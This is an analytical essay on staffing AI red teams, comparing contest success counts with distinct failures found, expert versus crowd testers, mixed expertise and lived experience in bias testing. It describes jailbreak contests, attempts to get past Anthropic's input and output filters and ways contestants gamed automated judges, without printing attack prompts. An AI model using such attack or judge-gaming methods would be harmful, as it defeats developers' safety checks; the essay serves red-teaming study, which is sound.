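The largest counts come from an earlier contest on the same platform, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers had written 44 scenarios in advance, each with a specified harmful goal, and tested 22 models, so the successes covered only 968 combinations of model and scenario, with an average of about 64 each. Every model eventually failed in every scenario. After that, more successes could reveal new routes to the same failures, but could not increase coverage of the organisers' list.

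The number of successes grows in proportion to attempts, while the number of kinds found levels off. Suppose a system has one easy kind of failure, which appears in 3% of attempts, and ten hard kinds, each of which appears in one attempt in 100,000. If n is the number of attempts, then on average

successes = n × (0.03 + 10 × 0.00001)

kinds found = (1 − 0.97ⁿ) + 10 × (1 − 0.99999ⁿ)

After 1,000 attempts, testers will on average have had about 30 successes and found 1.1 kinds of failure. After 10,000 attempts, they will have had about 301 successes but found only 1.95 kinds, so the extra 9,000 attempts add less than one new kind of failure.

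Real contests may be even more repetitive, because people reuse what works. In the 2026 contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. They sometimes rose faster, which may reflect people reapplying a newly discovered method. The models generally stayed the same during the contest, so an attack that worked once could work again. In a bug bounty programme, by contrast, a company can fix a bug once someone reports it, which makes the next one harder to find. The contest organisers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with a few words changed still counted as new.

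Prizes can encourage this repetition. The 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes for the total number of successes, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. Only the prizes for being first clearly favoured finding something new. Some successes also exposed no meaningful failure. In one scenario, contestants had to make a model speak French against its instructions, and the automated judge accepted a single word repeated 100 times. A contestant who learns what the judge will accept can climb the rankings without finding anything a developer needs to know.

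### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the people who solve both

Increasingly difficult tasks show skill better than a total does. In September 2025, the bug bounty platform HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day event with eleven tasks that required players to extract hidden information from AI systems or manipulate their output. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 213 of the 217 active players (about 98%) solved the introductory task and 74 (about 34%) solved the final one.

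The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because "active" meant having solved at least one task. Another 287 people registered but solved nothing, and it is unclear how many of them tried. The 34% is a share of all active players, including 47 who never started the final task. Among the 170 who did, 44% succeeded.

Almost all the players who solved the final task had also solved the other ten. In the published counts, 123 players solved the other ten tasks, and 72 of them (59%) solved the final one. Of the 47 other players who tried it, two (about 4%) succeeded. Differences between players therefore seem to carry over from one task to another, as they must if an organiser's trial is to predict later results. This evidence comes directly from AI red-teaming, although some entrants may have been teams, which Bozdemir and colleagues do not separate from individuals.

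Skill is probably not the whole explanation. Players who solved ten tasks had also shown persistence, and the published results don't show whether players who spent more hours were more successful. Still, time seems unlikely to explain a gap of 59% to 4% among people who all attempted the final task. Repeating the event with a fixed time for each task would give a much clearer answer.

### Screened experts and short sessions

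Anthropic collected almost everything needed to test whether experience predicts success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a programme in which the company asked red teamers to get past filters on a model's inputs and outputs. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Applicants reported whether they were newcomers, part-time hobbyists or full-time bug bounty hunters. A language model graded their answers to open questions for skill, effort and ethics, and the company admitted the highest scorers.

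About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, or roughly 26 hours each. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total and offered up to $15,000 for a report. To win the full $15,000, a red teamer had to find one method that would draw detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. None of the 113 reports contained such a method. By the strictest standard of detail, the most successful person got answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports.

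This result is stronger evidence about the filters than about the red teamers. There was no comparison group of unscreened people, so the failure of a selected group does not show that selection was useless. Sharma and colleagues report the application scores, experience levels and results separately. Linking these with hours from the usage logs would show whether experienced people achieved more per hour. The analysis would probably understate the value of skill because most people with low application scores never got in, a problem known as restriction of range.

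The programme's scoring rule also missed a useful find. One report at first seemed to have succeeded completely, but the company found that an error in its setup had let some text through after the filter had flagged it. The report therefore did not count as a success against the filters, though it exposed a real weakness in the system around them. By contrast, many of the highest scores came from exploiting the grading method, for instance with very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms.

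Earlier exercises had some of the same problems. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected a dataset of attacks from roughly 300 crowdworkers. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. This concentration is similar to that in the 2026 contest, and it too shows mainly that some people did far more than others. Some workers also reused a template with small changes, which is a sensible way to complete many paid tasks but a poor way to find new kinds of failure.

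At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, organisers limited the time instead. About 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions, though they could queue for another turn. Limiting the time makes scores easier to compare, but such a short session leaves a lot to luck. Suppose each person can make 30 attempts. Someone who succeeds in 3% of attempts has a 40% chance of finding nothing, and someone who succeeds in 6% still has a 16% chance. A ranking based on one such session would put many people in the wrong order.

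### A few strong testers or many

The detection formula can turn a difference in skill into a number of people. If a strong tester finds a failure with probability s and a weak one with probability w, the number of independent weak testers who together match the strong one is

m = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − w)

For the final task at the HackerOne event, s was about 59% and w about 4%, so one strong player was worth about 20 weaker players who tried it. For the introductory task, which nearly everyone solved, a strong player was worth little more than one weaker player. Skill should therefore matter most for failures that are hard to trigger, such as those that require several steps or getting past layered defences.

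Differences in pay can make a crowd of less skilled testers better value than one expert. At the extremes of pay that Feffer and colleagues reported, ten hours of a security professional's time cost about as much as 52 brief sessions. Suppose the professional has a 59% chance of finding a particular failure. If each brief session has a 4% chance, 52 of them have about an 88% chance of finding it, and the crowd is better value. But the 4% comes from the weaker players at the HackerOne event, who had up to ten days, so the chance for a brief session may be lower. If it is only 0.5%, 52 sessions have a 23% chance of finding the failure, and the professional is much better value. No one seems to have measured these chances for the same failure, so an organiser has to guess which case applies.

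The calculation also covers only a single failure. A tester who is twenty times as good at finding one kind of failure may be no better than average at finding another, especially one that depends on knowing a particular job or language. Strong testers may also share blind spots, and even the best may run out of new failures to find in one system. For a broad search, several good testers with different training are therefore a better choice than one exceptional tester. A large crowd makes most sense when ordinary users might stumble on the failures and someone has time to sort through the duplicates.

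A trial on tasks of increasing difficulty is probably a better way to identify strong testers than stated experience or past contest totals. The organiser should give everyone the same time and targets, and count distinct failures, with more credit for hard ones. Some of the people who do best in the trial will do less well afterwards, because luck will have helped them. Luck should matter less in a trial of several hours than in one of fifty minutes, so the longer trial should be a better guide. It could also produce useful findings if the organiser runs it on the system that needs testing.

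## Whether mixing kinds of expertise finds more failures

A team of excellent security testers could spend a week with a medical chatbot and never notice that it recommends the wrong operation. Developers give reasons like this for recruiting red teamers from several professions. This is plausible, but hardly anyone has measured how much a mix helps. And if the team's size is fixed, adding a clinician means having one fewer security tester.

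### What developers claim

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company chooses outside red teamers. Staff first decide which areas to test, considering the model's expected capabilities, problems with earlier models, and likely uses. They then look for suitable people, such as natural scientists, security specialists, and people who know a region's politics or speak a particular language. For the o1 models, the outside campaign covered attempts to get past safeguards, requests for help planning real-world attacks, natural science, and AI research.

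OpenAI doesn't report how many failures each kind of tester found, so we can't tell from this how well its approach works. The company argues that as models become more capable, people need to know more to judge whether an output is dangerous. That is a good reason to recruit experts, but not necessarily a mix of them. If a developer is worried only about chemical weapons, a team of chemists may be the best choice.

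Microsoft made a stronger claim in July 2026, when it announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). According to its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, finding many of the most dangerous failures takes deep knowledge of a field, a language or a region, and no single internal team has all of it. EXTRA includes a network of specialists who will help with red teaming, and it makes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, puts the University of Washington's gift at $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group.

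The gifts are unlikely to show whether outsiders find failures that Microsoft's own team misses, because the labs can spend the money on whatever research they like. The specialist network could show this if Microsoft recorded which failures only the outsiders found, but the announcement contains no such figures. Microsoft bases its claim on its red team's experience testing more than 100 products, but the team can't tell from that experience alone how many failures a different team would have found in the same time.

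### A mixed exercise with nothing to compare it to

The healthcare workshop described earlier comes closest to direct evidence. Balazadeh and colleagues argue that clinicians can help identify failures that developers without clinical training may not recognise. Of the 46 participants, 18 said they had a clinical background, in specialties including oncology, liver disease, emergency medicine and paediatrics. The others came from computing, engineering and other fields. Groups averaged 1.5 clinicians and 2.3 other members.

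The organisers assumed participants had no experience with language models and began with a warm-up. They then told participants to act as well-meaning medical staff rather than attackers. Skill at getting past safeguards therefore mattered little, and the exercise mainly tested whether people could think of realistic questions and recognise bad answers. Of the 32 prompts that drew a potentially harmful response, 15 asked about treatment. The most common problems were invented facts and misread images (six cases each), followed by incorrect medical knowledge and fixation on a misleading detail (five each).

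Some of these failures took clinical knowledge to recognise. One model favoured a knee replacement for a patient whose symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa, and few engineers would have noticed the mistake. Other failures were easier to spot. A model that received the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, described a significant improvement. Another model made up a liver disease score for one of two transplant candidates, which any careful reader could have caught by checking the question. But it probably still took a clinician to think of asking about transplant priority.

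The workshop can't show how much the mix contributed. Every group had a clinician and none consisted only of clinicians, so the mixed groups can't be compared with engineers or clinicians working alone. Some groups must have had more than one clinician, but the published results combine all the groups. Participants could also choose which model to test, and they reported failures without recording how many answers were fine. An earlier medical exercise by Chang and colleagues, also with clinical and technical participants, identified 143 prompts that drew an inappropriate response. That larger number is not evidence of a better mix, because the two exercises used different models and definitions of failure.

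A comparison would also need more groups than the workshop had. The groups reported an average of 2.7 prompts each. If four mixed groups reported 16 prompts and four groups of clinicians reported 8, the mixed groups would seem twice as good. But if each prompt were equally likely to come from either kind of group, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time.

### Diversity in ordinary work teams

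Team researchers have far more data on mixed groups, although almost none of it comes from fault-finding tasks. They usually distinguish three kinds of diversity. Job-related diversity covers differences in professional function, such as engineering or marketing, and in length of service. Demographic diversity covers age, gender, ethnicity and nationality. Cognitive diversity covers personality, values and education. A red team that mixes security engineers with nurses has job-related diversity because its members work in different professions. They also have degrees in different subjects, which some researchers class as cognitive diversity.

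The largest analysis is by Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, who combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. Two earlier meta-analyses are by Bell and colleagues (2011) and by van Dijk and colleagues (2012), in *Defying conventional wisdom*. Their correlations with team performance are all small:

| Meta-analysis | Studies or reports | Job-related | Demographic | Cognitive |
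|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | 92 | positive for function, about 0.1 at most | negative for gender and ethnicity, about −0.1 at most | no separate category |
| van Dijk and colleagues | 146 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Wallrich and colleagues | 615 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A correlation of 0.04 is too weak to matter to most organisers. It means a team in the top half on job-related diversity has about a 51% chance of being in the top half on performance. But the link varies a lot between settings. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.15 and 0.23 in 80% of cases. If these correlations follow a bell curve, about six in ten are above zero. So someone who knows only that a team is mixed has little idea whether the mix is helping.

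What the members differ in matters more. Diversity in function, degree subject and nationality had small positive correlations with performance, while the correlations for age, ethnicity, level of education and values were not distinguishable from zero. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that differences help when they bring distinct knowledge into the team, though they admit that the positive results for gender and length of service don't quite fit. Some differences may do harm. In the meta-analysis by Peeters and colleagues, teams whose members differed more in conscientiousness tended to perform worse (correlation −0.24).

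### Why the averages are so small

Part of the explanation is probably that diversity has opposing effects. People with different backgrounds bring more knowledge, but they may also divide into "us" and "them", which psychologists call social categorisation. *It's about the process, not the product* (Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, 2024) combined 406 effects from 38,304 teams and found more social categorisation in demographically diverse teams. Members of a mixed team may also fail to share knowledge that only one of them has. If the benefits and drawbacks are similar in size, the average effect will be close to zero even though both are real.

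The data offer little support for the idea that mixing expertise helps nominal red teams, whose members work separately, more than ordinary work teams. In theory it should, because working separately removes most of the drawbacks of mixing. A nurse and a security engineer who never meet can't quarrel, and the organiser still gets both lists of failures. But Wallrich and colleagues found that the link between diversity and performance did not depend significantly on how closely members had to work together.

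The averages also combine very different tasks. Nearly half the teams in the 2024 analysis were management teams, and some studies judged them by their company's financial results, which depend on much more than the board's membership. The correlation between diversity and performance was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. The gap was almost the same between tasks that required creativity or innovation and those that didn't. Job-related and cognitive diversity were also more positively linked to performance when the work was complex. Searching for unknown failures resembles research more than routine management, so these figures are probably more relevant, but even a correlation of 0.058 is small.

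Earlier analyses reported larger differences between tasks. Hülsheger and colleagues (2009) found that innovation at work had a correlation of 0.15 with job-related diversity and −0.13 with demographic diversity. Bowers and colleagues (2000) found that uniform teams did better on simple tasks and diverse teams on difficult ones. Wallrich and colleagues warn that such comparisons often rested on few studies and probably include many false positives. Their own, much larger analysis found no significant difference between tasks that call for many ideas and those that call for one best idea. But this test used only a small part of their data, because most studies didn't describe the task well enough.

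Performance ratings are another problem. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that job-related diversity may appear more beneficial than demographic diversity because raters are biased, since the difference did not appear with more objective measures. The later analysis is consistent with this, finding correlations with performance of about 0.025 for both kinds of diversity when only objective measures were counted. A manager who expects a mix of professions to work well may rate such teams more highly for that reason, and an AI red team's organiser could make the same mistake.

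The most important limitation for red teams is that the usual measures of diversity ignore whether the members' knowledge is relevant. The most common measure, the Blau index, is

B = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of members in category k. A team of two security testers and two clinicians scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. So does a team of two security testers and two tax lawyers. For finding failures in a medical chatbot, the clinicians are obviously the better choice. The meta-analyses show that varied teams are on average barely better than uniform ones, but an organiser who wonders whether to add a clinician is asking about a particular gap in the team's knowledge. Evidence from ordinary work teams is a good reason to doubt that variety helps by itself, but a poor guide to the value of filling a known gap.

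### The theorem that diversity trumps ability

Supporters of mixed teams sometimes cite a mathematical result instead. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model a problem as a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A problem solver is a rule φ that starts from one solution, x, and ends at another, φ(x). The model assumes that

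- a solver never makes a solution worse, and applying the same solver twice has the same effect as applying it once;
- every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

The solvers also agree on what each solution is worth, and they take turns until nobody can improve the result.

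*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example in which two different solvers do better than two copies of the stronger one. There are four solutions, from a (the worst) to d (the best). Solver 1 can turn a into b and c into d, but gets stuck at b. Solver 2 can only turn b into c. Solver 1 is better on average, but starting from a, neither can reach d alone. Together they can, because solver 1 turns a into b, solver 2 turns b into c, and solver 1 turns c into d. Two copies of solver 1 would stop at b.

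The theorem concerns groups drawn from a pool with unlimited copies of each solver. If its assumptions hold, then at some group sizes a random group will, with probability one, outperform an equally large group of the best individual performers. Page has summarised this as "diversity trumps ability" and applied it to hiring.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is nearly empty. Her paper, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers, the best being number 1. Fifty throws produce a random group, which almost certainly contains all six solvers. The best group is the top fifty results from 10,000 throws, which are almost certainly all number 1. By assumption, fifty copies of number 1 do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares everybody in the pool with a single person, and it's hardly surprising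 that the whole pool does better. Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as first stated, because it needs the further assumption that no two solutions are equally good.

Romaniega adds that the theorem doesn't cover the choice Hong and Page described, in which an organisation has to hire either the 20 best of 1,000 applicants or 20 random ones. This is because the theorem treats the best performers as identical copies, whereas the top 20 applicants would be different people. Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, in which the more able group beats the diverse one, by allowing members to disagree and making the diverse group slightly less able, so which group wins depends on the starting assumptions.

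Hong and Page also ran a simulation that needed no copies. They tested 6,840 simple rules for finding the highest number in a list of 2,000, and ten random rules together beat the ten best. Thompson got the same result, but found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than a typical random group. Thompson concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the finding.

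Several philosophers have since defended parts of the original work. Singer (2019), in one of the replies that Romaniega mentions, argued that the random groups succeeded because of their diversity, not their randomness. Mayo-Wilson gives a more modest defence, that Hong and Page's work shows it isn't true by definition that the best individuals form the best group, since there is at least one way of modelling a task in which they don't. Many people assume that every team is like a relay team, for which a coach should obviously pick the fastest runners. In an interview with Farrell, in *Diversity isn't just about justice*, Page conceded that diversity and quality can conflict in some cases, but criticised the assumptions that ability has a single dimension and that a group's ability is the sum of its members'.

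The modest defence seems right, but it gives an organiser little guidance. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when. Much depends on the problem. Hong and Page's simulation assigned values to solutions at random, so finding a good solution didn't help predict which similar ones would be good. When similar solutions have similar values, groups of the best performers tend to do better. The failures of AI systems probably fall between these cases. In the 2026 contest described earlier, some attacks worked in many scenarios with small changes, which favours skilled specialists. But a chatbot's mistakes about liver disease may not help predict its mistakes about tax law.

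### Which assumptions a red team meets

| Assumption | In an AI red team |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what is valuable | Often false, since people disagree about which failures are serious |
| No member makes the result worse | Mostly true if members work separately, but in a discussion someone may talk the others out of a real failure |
| Everyone sometimes gets stuck | True |
| Someone in the pool can always make progress | Unknown, since there may be failures that nobody available can find |
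| Members take turns until nobody can improve the result | Rarely true, since most red teamers never see each other's work and time is limited |
| A second copy of a solver adds nothing | False, since a second security tester often finds failures that the first missed |
| The group can be large enough to include every useful solver | False for a group of four or five |

The theorem applies poorly to red teams mainly because of its assumption about copies. In the theorem, the best performers lose to a mixed group because fifty of them do no better than one. In practice, if one security tester has a 40% chance of finding a failure, two such testers working independently have a 64% chance. So the theorem is not good evidence for mixing red teams, though mixing may be a good idea for other reasons.

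The idea that one person can carry on where another got stuck is more useful. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that diversity helps in problem solving because people can combine their tools, not merely because a varied group searches more widely. Suppose a security tester has a 50% chance of triggering a medical failure but only a 10% chance of recognising it once triggered, so the tester has a 5% chance of finding it alone. A clinician has a 10% chance of triggering it and an 80% chance of recognising it, which gives 8%. If they work separately, there is about a 13% chance that at least one of them finds it. If the clinician also reads the security tester's transcripts, the pair has at least a 40% chance of finding it from those transcripts alone (0.5 × 0.8).

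These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a mixed team's advantage may depend on members seeing each other's work. Recruiting both people who can trigger a failure and people who can recognise it may achieve little if they never exchange transcripts. Exchanging transcripts should matter less when one person can do both, as with the ordinary medical questions at the healthcare workshop.

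Whether ability or variety matters more may also depend on the step of red teaming. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability when people estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems. By analogy, an organiser might want the most skilled people for a technically demanding attack and a more varied panel to estimate how serious its results are. No one seems to have tested this with AI red teamers.

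It is also unclear whether to put a clinician in every group, as the workshop did, or to keep clinicians together. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated people who solve problems and learn from their neighbours. The simulated networks did best when neighbours had different abilities. But keeping people with similar knowledge together worked better in the long run, because it preserved more variety across the network. The workshop lasted only two hours and its participants had to learn quickly from a clinician, so mixed groups were probably a sensible choice there. In a campaign that lasts months, separate groups of specialists might preserve more distinct approaches, though a simulation is weak evidence for that.

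### When a mix beats a team of specialists

How much a mix helps depends on what each person can find and how much each failure matters. Consider a medical AI system with two failures. Failure A is a security flaw that exposes patient records, and failure B is a subtle error in medical advice. Each security tester has a 40% chance of finding A and a 2% chance of finding B. Each clinician has a 5% chance of finding A and a 30% chance of finding B. If two of each work independently, then

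P(A) = 1 − 0.60² × 0.95² ≈ 0.68

P(B) = 1 − 0.98² × 0.70² ≈ 0.53

so they will find an average of 1.20 of the two failures. The table gives the same calculation for every possible team of four. In the last column, finding A is worth ten points and finding B is worth one.

| Security testers | Clinicians | Finds A | Finds B | Average number found | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 87% | 8% | 0.95 | 8.8 |
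| 3 | 1 | 79% | 34% | 1.14 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 68% | 53% | 1.20 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 49% | 66% | 1.15 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 19% | 76% | 0.95 | 2.6 |

If both failures matter equally, the even split is best, with about a 36% chance of finding both, compared with 7% for four security testers. It remains best until A is about 1.6 times as serious as B. From there up to about 3.5 times, three security testers and one clinician do best. Beyond that, four security testers do best, because replacing any of them with a clinician makes the team more likely to miss A, which outweighs the better chance of finding B.

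The result also depends on how good the clinicians are. If the failures are equally serious, adding two clinicians is better than adding two more security testers only if each clinician has at least a 13% chance of finding B. A clinician who doesn't know how to question a chatbot might fall short of that, which is a reason to give experts a warm-up exercise like the one at the healthcare workshop. An organiser could roughly estimate these chances with a short trial on planted failures, although rare failures would need many trials.

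Larger teams have more reason to mix kinds of expertise, even when one failure matters far more than the other. Eight security testers have a 98% chance of finding A, so a ninth would add little to that chance. If A is still worth ten times as much as B, eight security testers score an average of 9.98 points, while six security testers and two clinicians average 10.14. The mixed team's advantage is small, but with four people the all-security team was clearly ahead.

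The calculation probably overstates the value of uniform teams, because it leaves out the blind spots that testers with the same training tend to share. It also omits failures that the organiser never thought of. Organisers have a good case for hiring specialists in one serious kind of failure if they know it is the main risk, but more reason to recruit from several relevant professions if they have little idea what might go wrong.

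The first person from a new profession often adds the most. In the example, the first clinician to replace a security tester raises the chance of finding B by 26 percentage points, and the fourth by only 10. Unless one failure outweighs the rest, an organiser should usually recruit one capable person from each relevant profession before recruiting a second from any.

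## What lived experience, language and culture add

Some of the knowledge a red team needs comes from lived experience rather than a profession. People who grew up speaking Thai, or who have heard the same insult all their lives, know things that a doctor or a security tester may not. How much this knowledge helps depends on whether the job is to trigger a failure or to recognise one.

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, IMDA, contains an example of how different writing a prompt and judging the answer can be. A tester asked a model for a conversation between three prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of using drugs. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, and the tester reported this as racial stereotyping.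 Anyone could have written the prompt, but a reader from Norway would probably have seen nothing wrong with the answer.

Identity could matter in a red team even though demographic diversity barely predicts how well ordinary teams perform. Members' ethnicity or religion has nothing to do with the work of most ordinary teams, such as accounting teams, but a red-teamer who was raised Hindu may be better at noticing that a chatbot has insulted Hindus. The people affected also partly decide what counts as a failure. Whether a remark is demeaning, unlike whether a bridge will hold, depends partly on how the people it describes take it.

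### Matching testers to the group under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes the most direct test of whether identity matters, an early exercise run by Google DeepMind. In it, 227 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Each red teamer received instructions on which rule to make the model break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women. Members of that group were assigned half of the attacks on it, and outsiders the other half.

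Members were not clearly better than outsiders at eliciting failures. They succeeded in 41% of attacks in one comparison, against 35% for outsiders, and in 26% in another, against 29% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a useful advantage. Ranges calculated from the published significance tests run from members being about 1 percentage point worse to 13 points better in the first comparison, and from 9 points worse to 3 points better in the second.

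The instructions may also have removed much of the advantage that members would otherwise have had, since nobody had to think of a group or a type of harm to test. They strongly affected what people talked about. In similar-sized samples, about 25% of the STAR conversations fell into a cluster on gender and racial bias, compared with 4% of those from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had more freedom. Lived experience may matter more when testers choose what to look for.

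Recognising harm was a separate task. Two people read each conversation, rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and explained why. The organisers tried to choose raters from the group under attack, and they used medical professionals and fact-checkers for rules in those fields. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations and gave a third rating. These arbitrators usually saw some merit in both explanations. Raters commonly disagreed about whether a story that depicts discrimination also promotes it. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings, which preserves minority views that a majority vote would hide, but they did not test whether arbitration led to better decisions than a vote.

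Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, and outsiders in 41%. For the stereotypes rule, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. For both rules together, the paper's text gives 45% for members and 30% for outsiders, but the 30% looks like a mistake because the tables give 38% or 39%. Members and outsiders may not have rated the same conversations, so part of the gap could come from differences in what they read.

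Members also objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when a user said something prejudiced and the model did not challenge it. A panel with both kinds of rater would therefore probably catch more than a panel with only one. Such panels can be hard to assemble, and even Google DeepMind failed to recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted.

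### Whether more flags mean more failures

It is tempting to conclude from these ratings that members of a targeted group find more failures. But a rater can flag more conversations either by spotting more harm or by having a lower threshold. Imagine 100 conversations, of which 50 contain hate speech. Both of the following cases produce the flagging rates in STAR:

| Case | Rater | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Total flagged |
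|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members spot more harm | Member | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| | Outsider | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Members have a lower threshold | Member | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| | Outsider | 36 | 5 | 41 |

STAR can't show which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has an independent list of the conversations that were really hateful. There is some reason to defer to group members' judgement, since they are the people hate speech harms. But members also disagree with each other, and some of the disagreements in STAR came from different readings of the instructions.

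Even if all nine extra flags are correct, they add to coverage only if they reveal a kind of failure that outsiders missed. They could be nine more instances of an insult that outsiders had already flagged elsewhere, or nine instances of a type of veiled allusion that outsiders never notice. Members and outsiders differed in what they objected to, which suggests that at least some of the extra flags are of the second type, but Weidinger and colleagues did not count distinct failures.

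A better experiment would have members of affected groups and outsiders probe the same model, then have both rate every transcript without knowing who produced it. For now, the evidence from AI red teams supports using members as raters more strongly than using them as attackers.

### Red teamers who attack a prejudice against themselves

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea to get a chatbot to express prejudice against people like them, and then to judge its answers. Many people in South Korea regard those who attended regional universities as inferior to those who attended prestigious universities in Seoul. Each participant had 45 minutes with a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. Of 82 attempts, the participants counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures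 and 14 as ambiguous.

Most participants began with general templates from the researchers and added situations that they had experienced, heard about or feared, such as job interviews and blind dates. One had worked as a private tutor and recalled hearing that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. Participants thought outsiders would have struggled to invent such scenes. They may be right, but the templates alone might have produced many of the successes. Participants also reused approaches that worked, so the 52 successes may include repeats of the same failure.

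The participants identified seven kinds of harmful behaviour. The most common were assuming that people from regional universities are inferior (35 cases), presenting discrimination as a fact of life (27) and convincingly imitating prejudiced speech (25). In 17 cases the chatbot added prejudices that the participant had not mentioned. Some answers advised people to overcome discrimination through their own efforts. Participants consistently judged this advice harmful, though an outsider might well have found it encouraging.

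Lived experience did not always make people harsher judges. Some of the chatbot's answers supported the stereotype with statistics, and many participants made themselves rate such answers as safe because they didn't trust their own hurt feelings. A few began to wonder whether the chatbot was right. So someone who knows a prejudice well may recognise it more easily, but may also have come to accept parts of it.

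Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so we don't know how many successes graduates of Seoul's top universities would have had with the same templates and 45 minutes. Participants who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes (a correlation of 0.49). But participants decided for themselves what counted as a success, so the more sensitive ones could have reported more even if their chatbots behaved no worse than anyone else's.

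The researchers also measured participants' wellbeing before and after the task. Distress rose sharply, with a d (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) of 1.08. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 86% of participants ended the task more distressed than they began. Negative emotions (1.0) and awareness of being stigmatised (0.71) also rose. Participants' regard for their own group fell (0.47), while their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

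Five of the 20 participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These results may understate the risk to an unscreened group, because the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Yet 14 participants said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Several said their successes made them feel both proud and hurt. The study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much of the distress came from attacking a prejudice against oneself and how much from reading hateful text of any kind. The researchers also did not check later how long the distress lasted.

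Kim and colleagues suggest counting a chatbot's good answers as achievements too, so that people don't succeed only by drawing out insults about themselves. This would be easy to try. If an organiser needs affected people mainly to recognise harm, other people could do the attacking, though reading the results may still be upsetting.

### English and regional languages in Asia

The case for recruiting native speakers is more straightforward, because someone who speaks no Vietnamese can hardly judge a chatbot's answers in it. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence tested how models behave across the Asia-Pacific region. *Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, 2025) describes the aim as establishing a baseline for AI performance across cultures and languages. IMDA brought 54 experts from nine countries to Singapore, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They tested four models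 in English and in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai or Vietnamese, acting as ordinary users rather than attackers.

The experts also helped decide what to test. In online workshops beforehand, they listed stereotypes in their own countries and voted on the most important ones. Indian participants added caste, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country often works against the young. A developer in California might have missed both. But about six experts can't speak for a whole country. The South Korean group prioritized gender, geography and physical appearance, and university background, which caused Kim and colleagues' participants so much pain, was not a separate category.

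Testers flagged model outputs they thought were biased, and an annotator decided whether to accept each flag. The table gives the share of flags that annotators accepted.

| Kind of bias | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47% of 218 | 70% of 352 |
| Geography or nationality | 49% of 180 | 65% of 330 |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 56% of 207 | 64% of 298 |
| Wealth and social status | 46% of 145 | 66% of 281 |
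| Biases specific to one country | 44% of 79 | 77% of 119 |
| All | 49% of 829 | 67% of 1,380 |

These shares measure how often annotators agreed with testers, not how often models failed. IMDA calls them success rates and suggests that safeguards may be weaker in regional languages, but warns that testers' fluency and other factors may have affected the results. Staff linked to IMDA judged the English outputs from the in-person event, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. If people who know a stereotype well are more likely to object to it, as the hate speech ratings in STAR suggest, regional annotators would have accepted more of the testers' flags even if the models behaved identically in every language.

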